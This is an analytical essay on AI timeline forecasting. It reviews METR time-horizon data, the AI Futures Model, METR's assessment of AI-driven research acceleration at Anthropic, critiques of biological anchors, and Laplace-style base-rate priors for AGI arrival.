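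In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that a computer can't easily mark to METR's tests. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

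The likely reason is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning is easier to apply when a computer can check the answer than when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

The philosophy task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) had already used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes how it works. Experts read a text that defends a position, then rate critiques of it on how central the point under attack is, how much they weaken that point, and whether they are correct, clear and free of irrelevant material. They also give each critique an overall rating. The dataset has 951 rated critiques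 on subjects including decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. A model does well if its ratings are close to the experts'. More capable models generally scored higher, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help. This matters for forecasts because reasoning models account for much of the recent acceleration in other areas.

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) replies that critics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Scores on LMCA have risen steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they will match those of experts in the first half of 2028. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, but says that conceptual reasoning, creative writing and research taste (the ability to choose good problems and experiments) may be improving more slowly than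 the rest.

Todd is right that a gap in level isn't a gap in speed, and LMCA has an advantage over the time horizon because expert parity is a level with a clear meaning. But this is parity at rating critiques, and a person can judge arguments well without being able to come up with good ones. The evaluation-design task is closer to a researcher's daily work, but the score on it is zero, so there is no trend to extend. How poor that score is depends partly on how many human proposals the same reviewers would have rejected.

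### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters' charts are wrong even about programming and research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared them with figures on how AI agents perform at real work inside two companies, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. For the other side of the comparison, he inferred the models' horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks rather than using horizons METR had measured. All his ratios are for 80% success.

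| Extrapolated horizon | Compared with OpenAI's | Compared with Google's |
|---|---|---|
| METR horizon inferred for the matching model | 33 times as long | 41 times as long |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| METR horizon inferred for the leading models on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

The last row implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. That sounds short for systems that, on METR's tests, succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a work week.

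Part of Naam's gap comes from his choice of an 80% success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the running of finished models. They also completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. That rate suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, roughly ten times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is only four to six times the 80% horizon. Naam's gap would therefore be about half as large at 50% success.

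Naam answers three objections from critics: that the Epoch index may be a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of the other two, and that some tasks are impossible. The third can matter more than it seems. METR removes or repairs tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but nobody does that for the requests a researcher makes in everyday work. If 12% of those requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 91% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's usual curve, that cuts the 80% horizon to about a third of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a quarter. This would explain the unusual ratio at OpenAI, but it would account for only a factor of three in the gap.

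Much of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is used to measure task length. If the companies used their own staff's time, and those staff outpaced outsiders by as much as METR's maintainers outpaced its contractors, that difference alone would make the companies' horizons 5 to 18 times shorter than METR's. Multiplying by three to account for impossible tasks gives a gap of 15 to 54 times, which includes both 33 and 41. This rough calculation suggests that METR's measurements and the companies' can both be right. If so, Naam's comparison is good evidence that a METR horizon overstates how much of an experienced employee's work AI can take over, but weaker evidence that the horizon is wrong about METR's own tasks.

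A constant gap would only delay the forecast date. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace, and a factor of 41 adds about another month. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continued for years, no fixed adjustment would correct the forecasts. But four months is only about one doubling, and the work was changing during that time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, found that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If tasks of a given length are also getting harder, progress will look slower than it is.

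The same September report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This figure and the 12-minute figure can both be true of the same agents, because the few-days figure covers only well-defined tasks and comes without a success rate.

The time horizon can even understate what agents can do on very well-defined projects. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a huge game to another system, projects that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested.

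### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

A forecaster who looks only at present scores can also expect too little progress. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation often works for tasks AI can already do at some basic level. But he thinks that extrapolation badly underestimates progress on tasks AI can't do at all, and that most of the future economic gains will come from those tasks.

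Erdil's examples are forecasts that described the AI of their day with minor improvements. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency, shortly before deep learning made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. The economist Daron Acemoglu later estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started from the 20% of work that language models might affect, assumed that automating 23% of it would be profitable, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil thinks this is a reasonable estimate for slightly better language models, but he expects systems within ten years that can do quite different things.

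A model can improve while its benchmark score stays at or near zero. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes about 1% of jobs. At 90% it completes 12%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Harvey LAB, a test of realistic legal work, may be an example. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 could not complete any of its tasks in March 2026, and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Extending the early scores in a straight line would have missed this rise. Scores on METR's evaluation-design task might also rise this way, but a zero doesn't show how close a model is to success.

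Erdil suggests starting from the human brain instead of extrapolating, because the brain proves that a machine for these tasks is possible. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and so about 10²⁴ by the age of 30. Leading AI systems already use that much in training, so he concludes that they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that finding one will take between the amount of computation people have already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, a physical limit on what evolution could have used. He treats each of the 15 tenfold steps in that range as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will cover three of those steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should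 be higher because extra computing power can make up for a worse algorithm.

This avoids choosing a benchmark score, but the 20% comes almost entirely from assuming that every step is equally likely. Erdil makes this assumption because he has no obvious way to narrow the range. The thousandfold growth by 2030 is itself extrapolated from a trend. The calculation also leaves out any help AI might give in finding the algorithm.

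## Models in which the causes of progress affect one another

Forecasters have answered the charge of static analysis most directly by modeling the causes of progress and letting them change. The best-known early model did this for computing power, spending and algorithms, but projected each one separately. Later models add feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

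### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes her method. She estimated how much computation the human brain does as it works, then how much it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount. She assumed that the training would need less computation over time as algorithms improved. Her forecast was the year when cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that training affordable.

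Nobody knew how much training such a network would need, so Cotra took several reference points, or "anchors", from biology. The lowest was the computation a person's brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the highest was all the computation animals' brains performed during evolution. She gave most of the weight to estimates between the two, which were for training a network about as large as the brain with current methods. Her median date was around 2050.

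In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) called this kind of forecast a trick that never works. His main objection was that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

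He also argued that the estimate was bound to be too high, because researchers would find cheaper methods before anyone could afford to train a brain-sized network with those of 2020. He gave as a possible example the mixture of experts, which divides a network into specialised parts. He didn't expect it to succeed, but many leading models now use it.

Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if this had been true since 2006, someone using that year's methods could have matched any AI system of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation. He thought this was plainly false.

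The 2050 date also made Yudkowsky suspicious, because it was thirty years from 2020, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. But one of Yudkowsky's examples of failed forecasts may be unfair. He said the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in 2010. Commenters found that Moravec's book put human-level machines about forty years ahead, in 2028, a date that no longer looks foolish.

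### Why the date came out late

Scott Alexander looked back at Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026; opening also on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026). He credits her with expecting the current AI boom and with seeing that larger training runs would keep producing better AI. She was also right that the supply of computation would keep growing. Yet Alexander considers her date about twenty years too late. Since AGI hasn't arrived, he is comparing her date with current forecasts, which he says mostly run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

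Simple arithmetic shows how good premises could lead to a late date. GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Kokotajlo wrote in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay that Cotra saw about a 50% chance that 10³⁵ operations would be enough with the methods of 2020. More computation and better algorithms would together have to cover the remaining factor of 10¹², or about 40 doublings.

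To close the gap by 2050, computation and algorithms together have to improve 2.5-fold a year. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, they provide about a 1.3-fold improvement a year, and computation has to grow 1.9-fold a year. Both have improved much faster than this. Training computation has grown four- to sixfold a year, and researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation a language model needs about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. If computation grows 4.5-fold a year, the combined improvement is nearly 13-fold a year, which closes the gap in about 11 years, by 2031.

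Cotra's actual model used changing rates and a range of targets, so this is only a sketch. But it shows that changing two growth rates can move the date by two decades while the target stays the same. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of the error. His deeper claim, that the required computation is impossible to know, is still untested because nobody has built AGI. Companies still build leading systems by training neural networks with enormous amounts of computation, as Cotra assumed they would.

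### The research equation

In Cotra's model, algorithms improved at the same rate no matter how good AI had become. Yudkowsky recalls raising a similar problem with Ray Kurzweil in about 2004. He asked why Moore's law would continue at its old pace for decades after AIs became able to do research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil answered that the faster research was what would keep it on pace. That could be true if improving chips became harder at the same rate as research sped up, but a forecaster would need a reason to expect the two rates to match.

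Many later models deal with this through an equation that economists developed to describe research in general:

growth rate of software = *δ* × labour^*λ* × level^(−*β*)

The level of software measures how efficiently developers use computing power. If it doubles, they can train an equally good model with half as much. Labour is the amount of research work, and *δ* is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent *λ* describes how much extra labour helps. If *λ* is 1, doubling labour makes software grow twice as fast. If *λ* is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work, doubling labour makes it grow only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent *β* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time the level of software doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^*β* unless labour increases.

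With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows down. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. If companies instead increase their research staff at a steady rate *n*, the growth rate of software settles at *λn*/*β*. A trend can thus be straight on a logarithmic chart because growth in the number of researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems.

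When AI does the research, labour depends on the level of software. Suppose the two rise in proportion. The equation becomes

growth rate of software = *δ* × level^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, stays steady if they are equal, and fades if *λ* is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Here is how long it takes to complete several doublings if the first takes 12 months:

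| Each doubling, compared with the last | *λ* − *β* | Two doublings | Four doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the same time | 0 | 24 months | 48 months | 120 months |
| Takes 20% less time | 0.32 | 22 months | 35 months | 54 months |
| Takes 20% more time | −0.26 | 26 months | 64 months | 312 months |

The cases are hard to tell apart from early results, as are the curves fitted to METR's data. The fastest and slowest cases are less than five months apart after two doublings but more than twenty years apart after ten. Including feedback in a model addresses the objection that forecasters hold the causes of progress fixed, but the predicted date then depends on the difference between two exponents that nobody has measured well.

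Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the simple assumption that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research effort is the square root of labour × computing power. If computing power is fixed, four times the labour only doubles the effort, so the exponent on labour is halved. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.6, growth speeds up when computing power increases along with AI labour, since 1 is larger than 0.6, but fades when computing power is fixed, since the halved exponent, 0.5, is smaller than 0.6.

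Historical data is of limited use for separating the effects of these inputs, because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman agreed that if two series always moved together, their history couldn't show which had the larger effect, but he thought that experiments with old and new software could.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, gave an example from chess in the same discussion. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about 50 times less computation than the winner. With modern hardware, it could have won for well under a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the 1995 standard, but software looks more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old algorithms could hardly have reached it on any amount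 of hardware. The contribution of each cause depends on how far the other has advanced, so a forecaster can't simply add them up.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built a larger model around this kind of feedback. The model starts with forecasts of computing power and the number of human researchers. Programmers and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The company uses the results to improve its software. Better software and larger training runs raise "effective compute", which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI gets better at programming and at choosing experiments, which speeds up the next round.

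The model estimates when a series of milestones will arrive, including the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Forecasters give a range of values for each uncertain number. The model draws one value at random from each range, simulates the coming years, and records when each milestone arrives. It repeats this many times, and its probability that a milestone arrives by a given date is the share of runs in which it does. The forecasters then adjust the result by hand for whatever the model leaves out.

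The forecast depends heavily on how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Lifland and colleagues had doubts about time horizons, so in August 2026 they added two other ways to estimate this amount, one from AI companies' revenue and one from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the uplift method. They also give a simple version without feedback, which assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the added part, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

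The inputs were uncertain. Anthropic's employees had reported an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. This implies a doubling time of two months, or about three and a half after a correction for an unusually strong model. A doubling time of three and a half months would bring the date forward to November 2027. But METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, in a study it thought was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An initial uplift of 1.2 with the five-month doubling time would give a date of May 2029.

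After combining the three methods and making their adjustments, the forecasters gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland), assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland still gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. All three used the same equations, so the differences came from the numbers they put in and the adjustments they made afterwards.

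### A physicist's critique of the earlier model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model used in *AI 2027* to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The forecasters gave about 40% of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon on this curve became infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When someone else changed the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

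titotal thought the reasons for this curve were weak, and objected that the original model treated the 10% as certain. He also ran the feedback part of the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of AI. Yet one of the forecasters had estimated in the same document that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster. The forecasters had set the present speed-up to a plausible value without checking what their equation implied about earlier years.

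titotal also found problems with the second method. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. He first called this a falsehood, but withdrew the word when he found that a table had given the dates. The team had also promoted the forecast with a graph that did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that the graph was unrepresentative.

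Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, promised to fix several mistakes and paid him a $500 bounty. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and said people needed some forecast to make decisions. At first they expected the corrections to have little effect on their median, but they later edited their reply to say the effect might be significant. They challenged critics to build something better, but titotal declined, arguing that people should choose plans that work under many dates.

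The critique's objections to how the model was built were strong. A model with feedback should at least reproduce the recent past, and this one had trouble doing so. The faster growth of time horizons in 2026 doesn't show that the curve he attacked was right, since a single change of pace fits about as well. His objection to the model's complexity was also fair. METR's data then had 11 points and the model had at least nine adjustable parameters, so a good fit would have been little evidence for the model.

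### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team studied training computation, staffing, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

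Their main public measure was an internal version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark questions are, this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, it fell to 1.4.

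Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased internal models are much harder to fit to that account. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

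METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

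Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that donors fund METR and that it accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. This makes METR more independent than the company's own researchers, but its independence doesn't allow anyone else to repeat the analysis.

Lifland and colleagues concluded from the assessment that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic is roughly that progress at 1.9 times its old speed has an excess of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. The other estimates give quite different results if AI's share stays at 80%:

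| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Total | Part due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains that doubling the pace of overall progress would require far more than doubling research labour. Progress comes from software and from larger training runs, and METR found that the training runs did not cause the change, so software has to account for the whole increase. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it supplies two thirds, the figure is two and a half. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. She assumes that the speed of software progress rises with the square root of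 research labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the necessary increase by now may be around tenfold. She describes this as giving each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, 12-fold, in informal polls.

### How the forecast changed in November

The size of the speed-up surprised the AI Futures Project, which had made many of the earliest forecasts. Less than three months before, its model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's numbers, which were the most aggressive. In *AI 2027*, AI reaches that speed-up five months later than METR's figures imply. Kokotajlo had recently given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but now he and his co-authors all thought it would probably arrive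 in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

They calculated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
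| Keep only the runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |

The close agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on information from the same company over roughly the same year. Most also leave out feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. For example, extending the trend in research taste in a straight line puts SAR in 2027 even if AI does not speed up research any further. Including feedback mainly makes that date earlier.

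Only the last method uses the full model. The forecasters kept its equations and ranges but discarded every random run that did not match METR's estimate. The remaining runs have unusual combinations of values. This is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model's structure is right. But if the surprise means that the structure is wrong, the remaining runs may match the speed-up by accident and be of little use for predicting what comes next. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because runs that fit both figures tend to have slower growth. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the original error but reached no firm conclusion.

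A forecaster who had given the speed-up a 4% chance also has to consider whether METR's estimate is too high. Suppose METR's method would report a 1.7-fold speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. The report should raise her probability from 4% to only 25%. If the second rate were 2% instead of 10%, her probability should rise to a little over 60%. She can't tell which rate is closer to the truth without seeing the redacted evidence. Lifland and colleagues say that the METR report influenced them more than any other single source of evidence.

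### Other explanations for the speed-up

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely accepted METR's findings at first, but in November he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that forecasters were giving AI too much of the credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in that used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. He thinks it would be strange if Anthropic hadn't done so. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI gives researchers no extra help.

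Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of a 12-fold speed-up, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Employees had given them by answering polls with emoji on Slack, a messaging service. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, than give up the best AI models. The 98% figure assumes that a team's pace rises with the square root of its size, so that one researcher in 49 could match the full team's pace without AI if AI made the work seven times as fast. Tadepalli suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would accept this comparison. He wrote his own review of the METR report about five times as fast with AI's help, but knew that this speed-up didn't apply to the rest of his work.

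OpenAI asked its researchers about the trade-off more directly. At the median, they said they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Using the same square-root rule, Tadepalli calculates that this speeds up researchers' work by a factor of only about 1.3 and overall progress by 1.10 to 1.12. Comparing the latest AI with GPT-5.2 is a reasonable way to measure what changed after October 2025, but it leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave. The answers also come from a different company, where AI may help less.

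Multiplying 1.24 for experimental computing power by about 1.11 for labour gives nearly 1.4. That matches METR's estimate when other companies' models are included, but is well below its main estimate of 1.9. Tadepalli thinks AI's true effect on labour was somewhat larger than the OpenAI answers imply, so his explanation doesn't depend on these exact figures. But explaining the full 1.9 would require considerably more help from AI, a much larger increase in experimental computing power, or some other cause.

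Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest models did very well on benchmarks in November. If AI-assisted research were already decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as he acknowledges, DeepMind may still be behind on models it hasn't released.

### Bottlenecks

Ege Erdil, who thinks extrapolating from present abilities underestimates AI's eventual effects, nevertheless expects slower progress than the AI Futures Project does. In 2025 he put AI that could replace a remote worker about two decades away. One reason is that he considers research labour and computing power poor substitutes for each other. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. A stricter formula might be

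research effort = 2 / (1/labour + 1/computing power)

where labour and computing power both start at 1. If labour increases tenfold and computing power stays at 1, effort rises to only 1.8. However many AI researchers a company then adds, effort never reaches 2, because they spend their time waiting for experiments.

METR's estimate is evidence against a limit as tight as this one. If overall progress has doubled while computing power has stayed on its old trend, software must be improving at more than twice its old rate, which this formula doesn't allow when software growth is proportional to effort. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the assessment rules out strong versions of the bottleneck view. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and that some new algorithms may work only at a larger scale, so researchers would need bigger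 training runs to find them. But his conclusion assumes that only labour has sped up. If Tadepalli is right about experimental computing power, a fairly tight bottleneck may still fit what METR saw.

Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from the report. He is now much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, because AI is better at the work and improving faster than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that automation would make progress keep accelerating without more computing power. For that to happen, better AI must add enough labour, the labour must add enough research effort, and the effort must improve AI enough to start a stronger round of improvement. The report changed his view of the first condition a great deal and of the other two only slightly, and he says that continued acceleration is still uncertain. Even without it, he expects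 full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

A fully automated AI laboratory would still have to produce AI that is good at everything else. The AI Futures Model treats that broader AI, which it calls TED-AI, as a later milestone on the same path, so evidence that research is speeding up also moves its forecast for TED-AI earlier. Tadepalli objects that this assumes the point in dispute. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI will become very good at AI research, but think that other work requires data and experience that a laboratory can't generate on its own computers. METR measured progress mainly on well-defined tasks at an AI company, so its assessment provides little evidence about how long it would take to gather that data and experience.

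## Base rates: forecasting from how often such things happen

A forecaster who distrusts every model of AI research can still estimate how often people have succeeded at anything comparable to AGI. That frequency is called the base rate, and the set of past cases used to calculate it is the reference class. This approach needs no theory of what drives progress, so critics can't object that the theory leaves out a cause. But nobody has built AGI, so the record of attempts to build it contains only failures.

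### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced the same difficulty when he asked how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last *n* days. Dividing the number of failures by the number of days gives a chance of zero, which is far too confident after three sunrises. Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown chance *p* on every trial, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Each trial without the event makes high values of *p* less plausible. After *n* such trials, the event's chance on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2).

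By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without AGI, counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956. The rule therefore gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson (2021) calculates this figure in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* and then rejects it. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. In 1956 *n* was zero, so the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more than even the Dartmouth organisers promised. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, rising to 99% if each trial is a month and falling to 83% if each is two years.

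After 64 years, counting in months instead of years barely changes the result, but the result is still too optimistic. Laplace's rule gives no reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year except that it hasn't arrived yet, although people knew in 1956 that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in a year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson's shorter account of the problem, applies the rule to the Gherkin, a London office tower completed in 2003. The rule gives the tower an even chance of collapsing in its first year and, after 19 years, a 1-in-21 chance of collapsing in the next. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, by Sevilla and Erdil, suggests a different correction for events spread over time.

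### Starting from a lower chance

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lowers the chance of success on the first trial from 1/2 to 1/*N*. After *n* failures, the chance on the next trial is 1/(*n* + *N*), and the chance of failure is (*n* + *N* − 1)/(*n* + *N*). When we multiply the chances of failure for *m* trials in a row, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is therefore

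*m* / (*n* + *N* + *m* − 1)

With *N* at 300 and 64 failed years since 1956, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/(64 + 300 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. Laplace's rule would give the same chance if researchers had also failed for 298 years before the Dartmouth conference. Someone who chose *N* = 300 in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2255.

If *N* is large, decades of failure change the estimate very little. When *N* is 300, for example, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. To put the chance for 2021 to 2036 below 1%, a forecaster needs an *N* above about 1,500, so she must have thought AGI extraordinarily difficult before anyone tried to build it. Seventy years of failure is therefore a weak argument against AGI in the next decade or two, though it is a better argument against a method that would have predicted AGI by 1980.

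Another setting in Davidson's framework controls how strongly each failure counts. Doubling the effect of every failure lowers the 4.2% only to 3.6%, so the result depends mostly on *N*.

### Where the first-year chance comes from

Davidson based his choice of *N* on four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
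| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class he trusts most, Davidson lists 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list omits failed projects, his cautious estimate gives AGI only a 25% chance in its first hundred years of research, which makes *N* about 300. He checks this against the class of technologies under development in 2020. He supposes that scientists were pursuing ten transformative technologies and thinks it unlikely that even one would arrive within ten years, which counts against a high first-year chance for each.

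The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI least. Their base rate is also badly out of date after the wave of AI mathematics in 2026, which shows that even a carefully measured rate can fail when the conditions behind it change.

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak. He favours a first-year chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100, which gives AGI a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036.

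### Counting effort instead of years

Assuming a constant chance per year is a form of static analysis, because it treats 1957, when very few people worked on AI, as equal to 2026. The problem is clearer if the count starts earlier, say in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work that long. With *N* at 300, counting every year equally from that date lowers the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 to 0.22%. Davidson gets 3.1% when he weights each year by how much technology advanced, because the seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 modern ones.

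His more general fix is to count trials by research effort. In one version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI. Ideas tend to get harder to find, so he expects each 1% increase, rather than each fixed amount of research, to bring similar progress. He compares AI research, which grew by about 11% a year judging by the number of papers, with the whole American research workforce, which grew by 4.3% a year. A year of AI research therefore counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years without AGI then count as 159, the next 16 count as 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

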